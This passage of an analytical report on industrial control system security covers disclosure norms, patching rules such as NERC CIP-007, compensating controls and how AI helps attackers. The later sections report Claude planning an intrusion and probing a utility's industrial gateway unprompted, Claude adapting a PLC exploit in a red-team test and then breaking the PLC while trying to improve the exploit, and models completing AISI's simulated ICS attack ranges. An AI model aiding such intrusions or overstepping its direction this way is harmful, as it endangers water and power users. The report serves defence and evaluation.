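In May of that year, Dillon Beresford of NSS Labs, a security testing company, was scheduled to speak in Dallas about flaws in Siemens controllers. According to eWEEK, he and his co-speaker had promised to show that attackers could break into heavily protected plants without government backing. NSS Labs had been working with ICS-CERT on the flaws for only a week and a half. Beresford withdrew at the last minute after discussions with ICS-CERT and Siemens. Dark Reading's *Researchers Decide Not To Give SCADA Vulnerability Talk* (2011) gives his reason as concern for human life.

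Beresford said that nobody had censored him. His chief executive, Rick Moy, gave another reason for canceling the talk in a news report archived as Infowarrior's *SCADA hack talk canceled after U.S., Siemens request*. He said that Siemens's proposed mitigation had failed. If Beresford had given the talk, plants would have had the details of an attack but no working remedy.

The main argument for restraint is that control equipment lasts a long time. When a researcher publishes an exploit for office software, most users can install a patch within weeks, and the exploit soon becomes much less useful. A PLC may run for 10 to 15 years, and its owner may never patch it. An exploit published today could still work on many plants years from now and could cause physical damage.

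But keeping a flaw quiet doesn't stop others from finding it. CISA and its partners themselves warn vendors that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce the risk. A vendor that faces no publicity may also put off the repair. Dale Peterson, founder of the security consultancy Digital Bond, was unimpressed by the withdrawal for another reason. In a post on his blog, *SCADA Security Vulnerability* (2011), he found it hard to believe that Beresford hadn't understood how serious the flaws were until the day of the talk.

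About three weeks later, Siemens released a patch. ICS-CERT confirmed that it was effective, but ICS-CERT's *ICS-ALERT-11-161-01* (2011) notes that it fixed only some of the flaws. Beresford presented his research at another conference that August. The delay let Siemens fix part of the problem before the details came out. However, the cancelled talk had itself made headlines, so the episode is weak evidence of how fast Siemens would have moved without publicity.

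### Basecamp and the case for publication

Digital Bond took the opposite approach in January 2012, when researchers at its Miami conference presented Project Basecamp, a test of widely used controllers from several manufacturers. They had found serious weaknesses and hadn't told the vendors in advance, according to a news report that Products4Automation (2012) reposted. They also released working exploits. Rapid7 and Digital Bond announced that they would add Basecamp exploits to Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing defences by attacking them (Rapid7, *New Metasploit Module to Exploit GE PLC SCADA Devices*, 2012). ICS-CERT had to respond with public alerts within days.

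Peterson's blog explains the reasoning behind *Project Basecamp* (2012) by comparing the project to Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone in a coffee shop take over other customers' Facebook or Twitter sessions. Researchers had described the underlying weakness more than two years earlier, but the websites had not fixed it. After Firesheep, users complained so much that the sites soon offered encrypted connections and then made them the default. Digital Bond hoped plant owners would put the same pressure on PLC makers.

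The comparison has a weak point, because a website's owner can help every user at once by changing its own servers, while a PLC maker that redesigns its controller still has to persuade thousands of plants to buy it. Until they do, the public exploit threatens the plants more than the maker. A town with two technicians, for example, cannot replace its PLC in response to an exploit released at a conference.

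Supporters could reply that capable attackers don't need Metasploit. This is probably true of the people who made Stuxnet, but it is less true of people who know little about control systems, because a ready-made tool helps them most.

Another argument for publication is that owners need to know whether their own equipment is at risk. Digital Bond worked with the security company Tenable on seven checks that let owners test for some of the weaknesses without a working attack. These checks are more useful to a plant than an exploit, and they weaken the case for releasing one. The accidents Duggan describes are still a reason to try the checks on a spare controller first.

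### OT:ICEFALL and products that are insecure by design

Ten years later, the weaknesses that Basecamp had criticized were still common. In June 2022, Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a study of 56 flaws in nine vendors' products. All were "insecure by design", which TechTarget explains as weaknesses inherent in features the maker included deliberately. One example is a controller that executes any command without checking who sent it. CISA (2022) listed four categories: insecure protocols for programming the equipment, weak encryption or login checks, insecure updates to its built-in software, and normal functions that let an intruder run code.

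Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* presents itself as a sequel to Basecamp and notes that Triton and other malware had exploited such features in the meantime. If Basecamp was meant to be a Firesheep moment, it had not worked, at least not across the industry.

Forescout had disclosed the flaws through CISA, which published matching advisories. According to Tenable, four more flaws, at a tenth vendor that Forescout didn't name, were still going through disclosure. So Forescout criticised a whole industry in public without surprising the companies concerned. Basecamp's supporters could say that vendors listened in 2022 because of what had happened in 2012, and the record doesn't rule that out.

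Some people in the industry thought OT:ICEFALL had mislabeled an old problem. Ron Fabela, co-founder of the industrial security company SynSaber, said in Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022) that OT:ICEFALL described engineering choices that many people in the industry already knew about and that were never really meant to have CVE numbers. Forescout argued that the missing numbers were part of the problem. Owners manage risk by looking up known flaws, so a product with no CVE looks safe, especially if it has a security certificate.

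Fabela is right that giving a flaw a number doesn't fix it. But the people who already knew about the flaws were mostly specialists, and the technicians at the water works may well not know that their PLC accepts commands without checking who sent them. For them, the useful part of the advisory is the workaround. One measure recommended in 2022 was to use the physical switch that blocks program changes, the same kind of switch that staff at the refinery had left in the wrong position before the Triton attack.

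### More advisories and fewer people

The number of advisories has grown a great deal since Basecamp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* (2026) gives Forescout's figures:

| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ICS advisories | 67 | 508 |
| CVEs in them | 103 | 2,155 |
| CVEs per advisory | 1.5 | 4.2 |

That is nearly ten advisories a week. The average severity score rose from 6.44 in 2010 to above 8 in 2024 and 2025, though part of the rise may come from the move from version 2 of the scoring system to version 3, which tends to give higher scores. More people are looking for flaws, and features that nobody used to count as flaws now have CVE numbers, so the counts don't show that equipment is getting worse either.

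Since 10 January 2023, CISA has published a first advisory for each set of Siemens flaws but has referred readers to Siemens for later changes instead of updating the advisory itself. Vendors often revise the list of affected products or add a patch months later, so a technician who relies on CISA's version may wrongly conclude that a PLC is safe or that no patch exists. The ICS Advisory Project, an open-source effort, tracks the Siemens updates.

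The agency has also lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). CISA planned to hire about 300 people and was close to filling hundreds of posts in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), but the proposed budget for 2027 would eliminate nearly 900 more posts. In October the head of its vulnerability response work announced that she was leaving (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

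CISA dropped six free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). On 28 September it also ended a weekly bulletin of new software flaws that had run since 2004. CISA (2026) said it wanted to concentrate on flaws that attackers exploit or can easily reach, and told organisations to consult vendors' advisories directly. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) links the change to the large volume of flaw reports in the AI era. AI developers whose models find flaws have started to write their own disclosure policies.

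Security advisories for industrial control systems continue to appear. Japan Vulnerability Notes' *JVNVU#90821966* (2026) records five new ones on 12 November, all for Siemens products. The casework behind the advisories is probably the weaker point, because it depends on available staff. A vendor that ignores a researcher may take a national agency more seriously, but only if the agency has someone free to contact the vendor.

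### The European Union's reporting duties

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the European Union has made one part of it compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting. The Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including PLCs, and the reporting duties extend to products that were on the market before it took effect. The Act's other product rules apply from December 2027.

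The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the timetable for reporting. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that a flaw in its product is being exploited, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, or within a month for a severe incident. The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team where the manufacturer has its main base, and that team passes it on to the other countries where the product is sold.

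The flaw the researcher found would not trigger the reporting rules, since nobody has exploited it. The vendor could still take a year to patch it without breaking those rules. If an intruder then used the flaw against a water works, the vendor would have a day to warn the authorities. The Act also requires the vendor to tell affected customers what they can do.

The notices stay confidential at first, which creates a risk because a collection of exploited flaws without fixes would be valuable to an attacker. The Act partly addresses this by letting a national team delay passing a notice on for good security reasons, though only in exceptional circumstances.

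### The norms as rules

Four rules cover most of what the industry expects of someone who finds a flaw:

1. Tell first whoever can fix it. This is normally the vendor, directly or through a coordinator. If the weakness lies in how one plant has connected its equipment, it is the operator.
2. Publish what defenders need. They need to know which versions are affected, what an attacker could do, and how to patch the flaw or work around it. A workaround is worth publishing even if no patch will ever exist, as with many of the OT:ICEFALL flaws.
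3. Hold back working exploits. In a plant, the reasons for doing so can outlast the release of a patch by years. Digital Bond broke this rule deliberately, and it remains the most disputed of the four. Owners who want to test their equipment can usually do so with a check that stops short of an attack.
4. Set a deadline and tell the vendor what it is. Forty-five days is a common starting point, with more time for a difficult repair and less if attackers are already using the flaw. When the deadline passes without a patch, the second and third rules still apply, so the researcher publishes a warning and a workaround but keeps the exploit back.

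## Patching when a plant cannot stop

Once an advisory comes out with a patch, the operator has to decide when to install it. In a plant, the wait can last a year, and some patches are never installed.

### Why a patch waits

Suppose Microsoft releases a security patch for the operating system on the water works' engineering workstation. The technicians can't install it straight away, because nobody knows yet whether the control vendor's software will still run afterwards. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015) describes the stages a patch goes through. It is a technical report by the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Society of Automation (ISA), usually known by its number, 62443-2-3. The main stages would look like this at the water works:

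| Stage | Who is responsible | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Vendor and operator | Microsoft has released the patch, but nobody has tried it with the control software |
| In test | Vendor | The control vendor tries it on its own machines |
| Approved or not approved | Vendor | The vendor tells customers the result |
| In internal test | Operator | The technicians try it on a spare workstation |
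| Authorised | Operator | The patch passes, and they schedule it |
| Installed | Operator | It goes in at the next outage |

The operator's own test needs a spare system that closely resembles the real one. IEC also recommends backups before and after patching, another test before the process restarts, and a record of every change. This is a lot of work for two technicians, so most organisations save their patches for a routine maintenance outage, which may come quarterly, yearly or even less often. Some critical systems have no maintenance outages, so patches that need one can't be installed.

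The safety shut-off is even harder to patch. *Importance and Challenges of OT Patching in Line with ISA/IEC 62443-2-3* (Musbah, 2024) lists certification among the things a patch can affect. If an assessor has certified the shut-off with one version of its software, a new version may need another assessment. A warranty can also delay a patch if it covers only versions the vendor has approved.

Sometimes there is no patch to install. EmberOT, which sells monitoring software for industrial networks, reviewed flaws disclosed in 2024 and 2025. Its announcement, which Weekly Voice (2026) carried, reports that 7.5% of advisories concerned discontinued products that will never get a fix. Another 45% recommended a hardware upgrade, which a town would have to budget for and which would probably require a longer outage than a patch would.

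The IEC asks owners to list every device that can take updates, check regularly for new versions, and install tested patches at the next opportunity. It accepts that an owner may delay a patch if installing it would cost more than the risk, but says there is "no excuse for not evaluating the risk". This is advice, since a technical report isn't a binding standard.

### The 35-day cycle on the power grid

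The North American power grid does have a binding rule. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The current rule on patches, in NERC's *CIP-007-6*, applies to control systems that NERC's criteria class as medium or high impact. It has four steps:

1. The operator lists the sources it will watch for security patches, such as its control vendor.
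2. At least every 35 days, it checks which newly released patches apply to its equipment.
3. Within 35 days of finishing that check, it installs each applicable patch, writes a dated mitigation plan, or revises an existing plan.
4. It carries out the plan within the time the plan sets. Any extension needs approval from a designated senior manager or a delegate.

A mitigation plan states what the operator will do about the flaw and by when. NERC explains that patching a running system is sometimes a bigger risk to the grid than the flaw is. The deadline can therefore be an event, such as the next scheduled outage of at least two days, and there is no limit on how far away it can be. The operator can comply without ever installing the patch, and if the plan consists entirely of steps already taken, it is complete once documented.

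The cycle can also take about 70 days, because a patch released the day after a check may wait 35 days for the next check and another 35 for a decision. If the operator monitors its control vendor for patches instead of Microsoft, this period starts only when the vendor has approved the patch.

The rule also covers only flaws that have a patch. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), guidance from a regional grid regulator, advises operators to look for every flaw that could affect their systems, but the rule doesn't require this. Others think the rule already requires too much, and an article on Energy Central questions whether operators need to check every version of every product every 35 days.

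The successor standard, NERC's *CIP-007-7*, keeps the same cycle. FERC approved it and ten related standards in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

### How many flaws are urgent

Waiting to patch is reasonable only if most flaws can wait. Dragos sorts flaws in industrial equipment into those that need action now, those that can wait for the next maintenance period or a compensating control, and those that will probably never need action. The table draws on Dragos' *Launched* (2026), which summarises its annual report on 2025, and on the company's press release and slides. It gives both figures where these sources disagree.

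| Dragos's findings for 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Flaws that needed action now | 2% or 3% |
| Flaws that could wait or that a compensating control could cover | 71% |
| Flaws that probably never need action | 27% |
| Advisories with no patch or mitigation | 25% or 26% |
| Flaws with wrong severity scores | 15% or 25% |

The only large disagreement is over severity scores. In its press release, Dragos (2026) reports wrong scores for 25% of the flaws in two US government sources, while the slides give 15% of the flaws that Dragos assessed, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. In the slides, Dragos (2026) reports that 64% of the corrections raised the score and 31% lowered it. A low score that leads a technician to postpone a patch may therefore be wrong.

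Dragos has an interest in these numbers because it sells mitigations, and it says it had to supply ones the vendor hadn't for 52% of advisories. EmberOT also found that few flaws are urgent. Of 2,203 flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, only 29, or 1.3%, were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

The true number is probably higher than 29. The catalogue lists only confirmed cases, many plants have no monitoring that would reveal an attack, and attackers had little time to use flaws disclosed in late 2025.

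A small share of flaws can also affect a lot of equipment. *Reassessing the OT Threat Landscape* describes a study in which Claroty, another seller of industrial security, examined nearly a million OT devices. Claroty found that 12% of the devices had at least one flaw that attackers were known to have exploited, and that 40% of organisations had some of those devices insecurely connected to the internet.

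Old flaws also remain dangerous. Cisco Talos' *2025 Talos Year in Review*, which covers all kinds of computing, found that attackers used some new flaws almost immediately and kept exploiting others that had been public for years.

### What faster exploits change

In 2025, the median time from a flaw's disclosure to a public exploit was 24 days, according to Dragos figures cited in *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026). If AI cut this to one day, it would make less difference to a plant that patches once a year than one might expect.

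Say the water works has an outage every T days, and an exploit appears d days after the flaw becomes public. The flaw appears on a random day, so the wait for the next outage can be anything from 0 to T days. If the outage comes before the exploit, the plant is never exposed to it. Otherwise, the exposure is the wait minus d. Averaged over all possible days, this gives:

Mean exposure = (T − d)² / 2T

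With yearly patching and an exploit after 24 days, the mean exposure is 341² / 730, or about 159 days. With an exploit after one day it is 364² / 730, or about 181.5 days, which is 14% longer. The result depends heavily on how often the plant patches:

| Time between patches | Mean exposure, exploit after 24 days | Mean exposure, exploit after 1 day | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6 days | 14.0 days | 23 times as long |
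| 90 days | 24.2 days | 44.0 days | 82% longer |
| 1 year | 159.3 days | 181.5 days | 14% longer |
| 2 years | 341.4 days | 364.0 days | 7% longer |

An office that patches monthly used to finish before most exploits came out. It would lose nearly all of that advantage, which the water works never had. A second outage each year would cut the water works' exposure from 181.5 days to about 90, but it would mean stopping the dosing again. A compensating control that keeps attackers away from the PLC protects it for the whole exposure period and doesn't require an outage.

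Faster exploits leave less time to put the control in place. With 24 days' warning, the technicians could read the advisory and add a firewall rule in time. With one day they probably couldn't, and a grid operator that took the full 70 days to decide would be late in either case. The most useful controls are therefore those a plant sets up before anyone finds the flaw.

The calculation optimistically assumes that a patch exists on the day of disclosure and is installed at the next outage, but about a quarter of advisories offer no patch or mitigation. The calculation also treats every exploit as taking exactly 24 days, although that figure is a median and half take longer. It leaves out exploits that attackers keep private, like the one in Triton.

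The reassuring result no longer holds if AI also raises the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose that 100 serious flaws affect the plant's equipment each year and that attackers exploit 1.3 of them, in line with EmberOT's count. At 159.3 days each, they add up to about 207 days of exposure. Faster exploits raise the total to 236 days. If attackers also exploit twice as many flaws, it rises to 472. The total would also reach 472 if the share stayed the same but AI helped people find twice as many flaws.

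### The main compensating controls

Most compensating controls make the flaw harder to reach. The water works could take its modem off the internet, or put the PLC in a network zone that accepts connections only from the engineering workstation. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* notes that this kind of separation also slowed intruders and made them easier to notice. SANS sells courses on this subject.

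The technicians can also switch off the feature that contains the flaw. NERC points out that disabling one service may deal with several flaws at once. This works only if the plant can do without the service, and engineers make daily use of many of the insecure features that researchers have criticised. The key switch on some controllers partly solves this problem.

Virtual patching leaves the PLC unchanged and puts an intrusion prevention system in front of it to inspect network traffic and block anything that looks like an attempt to use the flaw. Musbah recommends virtual patching as a stopgap until the real patch is installed. However, the system has to recognise the attack, and it can't detect anything that arrives on a memory stick. It also has to let genuine commands through, since wrongly blocking one to the dosing pump could cause an accident.

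Monitoring can shorten an attack, although it doesn't keep intruders out. Dragos reports that organisations with a comprehensive view of their control networks took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware, compared with 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells this kind of monitoring, and organisations that buy it may be better prepared in other ways too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

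Remote access needs particular care because attackers often target the equipment that protects it. In 73% of the incidents Dragos has handled, attackers exploited remote-access equipment or reused stolen logins for it. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't repair a flaw in the equipment. One group exploited flaws in a remote-access product within 48 hours of their disclosure. A plant that relies on such equipment to protect an unpatched PLC therefore has to patch the equipment quickly.

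A plant can usually patch equipment near the border with its office network without stopping the process. Parsons, in *Risk-Based Vulnerability Management and Patching Industrial Systems*, suggests that patching the upper levels of the Purdue model may be less disruptive because staff can keep running the process from screens built into lower-level equipment. The water works could patch its remote-access computer this week and leave the PLC until the next outage. But Dragos places 22% of flaws near that border and 73% deep inside the control network, so a plant can handle only a minority of them this way.

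### Whether slow patching has become an excuse

Some people in the industry think plants use the difficulty of patching as a reason to do nothing. Al Lindseth, a consultant quoted by Sivesind, says protections once limited to offices are now practical in plants, but organisations often don't explore them deeply enough.

The figures give this view some support. Dragos found poor separation between office and control networks in 81% of its assessments, and Sivesind reports that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring. Many plants seem to have neither the patch nor much other protection, as NASA's auditors also found.

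The grid's rule makes this possible too, because the manager who approves an extension works for the operator, and a plan can be extended more than once. In a blog post, Alrich (2017) describes a grid operator who asked whether a mitigation plan could just explain the delay and give a date for the patch. The operator's auditor had already said that this wasn't enough, and a second auditor, whom Alrich consulted, said that the plan had to document how and when the operator would address the flaw.

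Vendors also cause some of the delay. In several incidents, Dragos told a vendor that attackers were exploiting a flaw, then waited more than 90 days for public disclosure while attacks continued elsewhere. But hasty patching can be dangerous, as the fire in NASA's oven showed, and most flaws never have a confirmed attack.

The critics are right about many plants, but they should object to the lack of protection during the wait rather than the delay itself. A mitigation plan is a fair way to judge a particular case. The delay is reasonable if the technicians at the water works have disconnected the modem, turned the PLC's key to block program changes and booked the patch for the spring outage. If they have only booked the patch, the town is accepting up to a year of avoidable risk.

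## What AI has changed for those who attack plants

The risk a plant takes by patching slowly depends partly on how much AI helps its attackers. This help, called uplift, is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available means, such as manuals, search engines and skilled friends. The public evidence from 2026 comes from real intrusions, a laboratory test and simulations. Hardly any of it compares attackers with and without AI, so it shows more clearly what people did with AI than how much AI added.

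AI has helped attackers much more with getting into a control system than with making the plant do something in particular. To stop the dosing at the water works, an intruder needs to reach the PLC and interfere with it. To raise the chlorine unnoticed, the intruder also needs process knowledge, which is an understanding of how this plant treats its water and what would reveal the change.

### An intruder who wasn't looking for a control system

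In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, and used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to explore it. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files and asked Dragos to help analyse the ones from the utility.

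Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote it up in Spanish. During the intrusion, Claude came across an industrial gateway, a server that passes data between control equipment and office computers. The intruder had shown no interest in control systems and no real knowledge of them, but Claude recognised the gateway unprompted, rated it a valuable target and tried to log in. It couldn't guess the password, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder ever reached the control system.

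Claude mostly made the intruder faster. Its main script ran to 17,000 lines and used publicly known techniques, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that AI cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours. Claude also identified the gateway within hours after the intruder gained access to the office network, which Dragos says would take a person considerably longer. These are experienced investigators' estimates rather than measurements, but they are probably right that AI sped up the work.

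For plants, the more worrying part is that Claude recognised the gateway. Someone who came to steal government records might easily have ignored that server. The vendor publishes documentation for the product, so the intruder could have looked it up, but only after wondering what it was. Dragos saw no new industrial capability, but it concludes that AI makes control systems more visible to intruders already in the office network.

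Dragos, which sells monitoring, also argues that firewalls, passwords and patches are no longer enough without it. That may be good advice, but the defense that worked in Monterrey was the password.

### Scripts for Siemens controllers

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August, describes attackers who were deliberately looking for industrial equipment. It warns that they were using AI to write exploitation scripts from public information and disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The PLCs at risk could be reached by outsiders and had outdated software or weak protection. Most of the targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

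The agencies think the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption, by refining their techniques on particular controllers and reading data from them to learn how each plant was set up. The advisory lists possible consequences, including equipment damage and safety incidents, but doesn't describe any that had happened.

The agencies are more definite about uplift. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working exploits for control systems. They may well have evidence they can't publish, but the advisory gives no figures, and it is hard to tell from a finished script how long its author would have taken without AI.

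They advise owners to find out which PLCs they have, patch them, keep them off the internet, restrict who can connect and watch for unusual activity, all of which would have made sense before AI. They add that owners who rely on contractors may not realise their equipment is exposed, which is how the modem at the water works could go unnoticed.

### Disruption without an exploit

The attacks that disrupted American water utilities that summer apparently didn't depend on AI, or even on an exploit. In late July, operators in several states lost the ability to monitor or control some of their PLCs. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) counted at least seven affected states on 30 July. By 20 August, the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported at least 12 affected states and more than 30 targeted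 water systems in Minnesota alone. CISA later said it had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The attackers usually got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem.

The failures were basic. In *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, McLaughlin (2026) reported for NPR that the PLCs accepted connections from the open internet and that some still had their default logins. The intruders changed settings, which locked operators out or cut the PLC off from its network.

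The effects varied widely. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the treatment plant stopped. Workers took the plant offline, drew on a storage tank and restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump manually. Clayton County, outside Atlanta, told residents to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. Staff at two New Jersey utilities switched to manual operation without interrupting the supply. Other utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

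The FBI and EPA attribute these differences to the equipment, what each PLC was doing, and whether staff could take over by hand. The intruders may have known none of this when they locked the operators out. An attacker who doesn't care what physical harm results can therefore cause it without process knowledge. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites, which could have been a more deliberate attempt to cause harm. The FBI and EPA don't say what the alterations did.

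Neither their notice nor CISA (2026), an alert from the same day, mentions AI. The attackers may have used it, perhaps to get through a long list of targets faster, but changing the settings of an unprotected PLC doesn't require it. Rob Lee, chief executive of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. Investigators suspected groups linked to Iran, though as of mid-August the US government had not officially named anyone.

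The attacks led to some changes. New York's governor announced $9 million in grants for protecting water systems, although the state was reportedly not among those attacked. A water industry association asked Congress to create a body to help set security standards, modelled on NERC in the power industry. The White House started Project Watershed 250, which brings in private security experts to help utilities protect their control systems.

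### Adapting an exploit to another controller

A better-protected PLC may require an exploit, and an exploit written for one controller may not work on a similar one. In September 2026 Forescout published a test of whether Claude could help its researchers adapt their working exploit for one PLC to a related PLC with the same, publicly known flaw. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that they succeeded after eight hours and 32 minutes, having spent $535.74 on the model.

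The job was harder than it sounds from those numbers, because a researcher guided Claude throughout. An early exploit didn't work. Claude then followed several false leads, and the researchers had to redirect it and switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the stronger Opus 4.6. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude had needed help "to focus on what to exploit and how".

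Once Claude had solved the main problem, it wrote two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes. It then tried to improve the exploit and left the PLC unusable. That result would have been enough for an intruder who only wanted to stop a pump, but a failure for one who wanted quiet control of a process, much like the mistake that shut down the refinery and exposed Triton.

TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* concludes that the researchers' effort and the cost of more than $500 make such attacks impractical for criminals. A criminal who hopes to extort money from a utility can surely afford $536, but most criminals lack a specialist who can tell when Claude has gone wrong. Neither ITPro nor Cybersecurity Dive reports how long Forescout's researchers would have taken without Claude, so the result doesn't measure how much Claude helps an expert. It is even less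 informative about beginners, because none took part.

Forescout says that "substantial barriers remain" but expects the cost and expertise required to fall as models improve. Models have already improved. In a later system card, a developer's report on a model's test results and risks, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Repeating the test with one of these models would probably take less guidance.

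### Simulated industrial networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get without such guidance. It runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network and takes 32 steps. Another, Cooling Tower, involves attacking an industrial control system and takes only seven steps, but proved harder.

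Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in AISI's first tests, in April 2026, because it got stuck in the simulated office network and never reached the control equipment, according to the news site The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed in the office network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. So these failures weren't evidence that control equipment itself is difficult for AI to attack.

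In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may be able to try more than once. If the true rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is:

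1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.66, or about two in three.

AISI's ranges are small, and the model starts with access to the network. The ranges have no security staff or security tools, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone. AISI cautioned that the results don't show how models would perform against defended company systems, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This limit is important for a large refinery, but less so for a water works with two technicians and no monitoring.

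Models released since May are probably better at this. In July, AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, which completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. METR, a research non-profit, found that the length of software tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and AISI's estimates for cyber tasks are similar. If that rate held from May to December 2026, models can now handle tasks roughly three times as long. Current models' success rate on Cooling Tower is therefore more likely to be above three in ten than below it.

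A cyber range still differs from a real plant, however good the models get, because its designers have made sure that the attack can succeed and have decided what counts as success. An intruder in a real plant has to work out which changes would have the effect they want, and whether some valve or shut-off that isn't on the network would prevent it.

### Process knowledge

Whoever wrote the ZionSiphon malware lacked that knowledge and apparently tried to get it from AI. The malware, which the security company Darktrace described in April 2026, was meant to find Israeli water and desalination plants and tamper with their chlorine levels. That makes it the closest real case to an attack on the hypothetical water works, but it didn't work. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* calls it a poor attempt to produce industrial malware with a language model. *ZionSiphon* by Nozomi Networks, another seller of industrial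 security, also finds that it couldn't have had a meaningful physical effect.

Darktrace had noticed that its sample of the malware was misconfigured, but Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos, argued that correcting the configuration wouldn't have helped. According to CyberScoop's *Dragos*, Wylie found that the names the malware used to recognise a desalination plant were fictional, probably guessed by a language model, and that the files for changing the chlorine were invented too. Dragos kept some of its analysis private to avoid helping the author fix the malware, which fits the norm of holding back working exploits.

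One amateur's failure doesn't show the limit of what AI can do, and a better model might have made up less. Claude also made mistakes in Forescout's test, but the researchers could recognise them and had a real PLC to test against. ZionSiphon's author seems to have had neither advantage. Without the facts about a plant, a language model can produce something that looks right but is wrong, and a person who doesn't know the plant can't tell.

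Much of what an intruder would need to know about the water works isn't public, such as how the dosing is set up, what the shut-off measures and how often the technicians test a sample by hand. A model is therefore unlikely to have learned it in training. Chris Hughes, one of two water operators in Cavendish, Vermont, told McLaughlin that poisoning the water remotely might be difficult, but talking to security experts had made him worry about other kinds of damage, such as a burst pipe.

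Stolen documents may shrink this obstacle, largely regardless of what models learn in training. A plant's drawings, manuals and past readings contain a lot of process knowledge, and language models are good at working through large piles of documents. The Monterrey intruder already used GPT models to process stolen data. CISA's warning that network diagrams have lasting value to an attacker therefore matters more than it used to, and confidentiality may deserve a higher priority at plants.

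Testing an attack will probably remain hard for longer. Langner thought Stuxnet's makers needed working centrifuges to rehearse on, and a language model can't supply those. An intruder who can't rehearse may shut the plant down by accident, as happened with Triton. That is better than an overdose that nobody notices, though a sudden shutdown can also do damage.

### Whether expertise is still a barrier

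Several organisations think AI is removing the need for expertise. The US agencies say this about exploits for PLCs. *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water industry's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, concludes from the Monterrey intrusion that more people can now target control systems, though it adds that AI-enabled attacks are not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, roughly how well attackers combine and direct their tools, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. The study covers all kinds of cyber misuse, but only by people whom Anthropic caught.

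Dragos emphasizes familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and open routes from the office network to the plant. It thinks these still determine whether an attack succeeds, and that alarm about AI distracts from them. Wylie complained that ZionSiphon took time away from work on Volt Typhoon, a China-linked group with a record of getting into American infrastructure. According to CyberScoop, Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known pieces of malware that can threaten industrial control systems.

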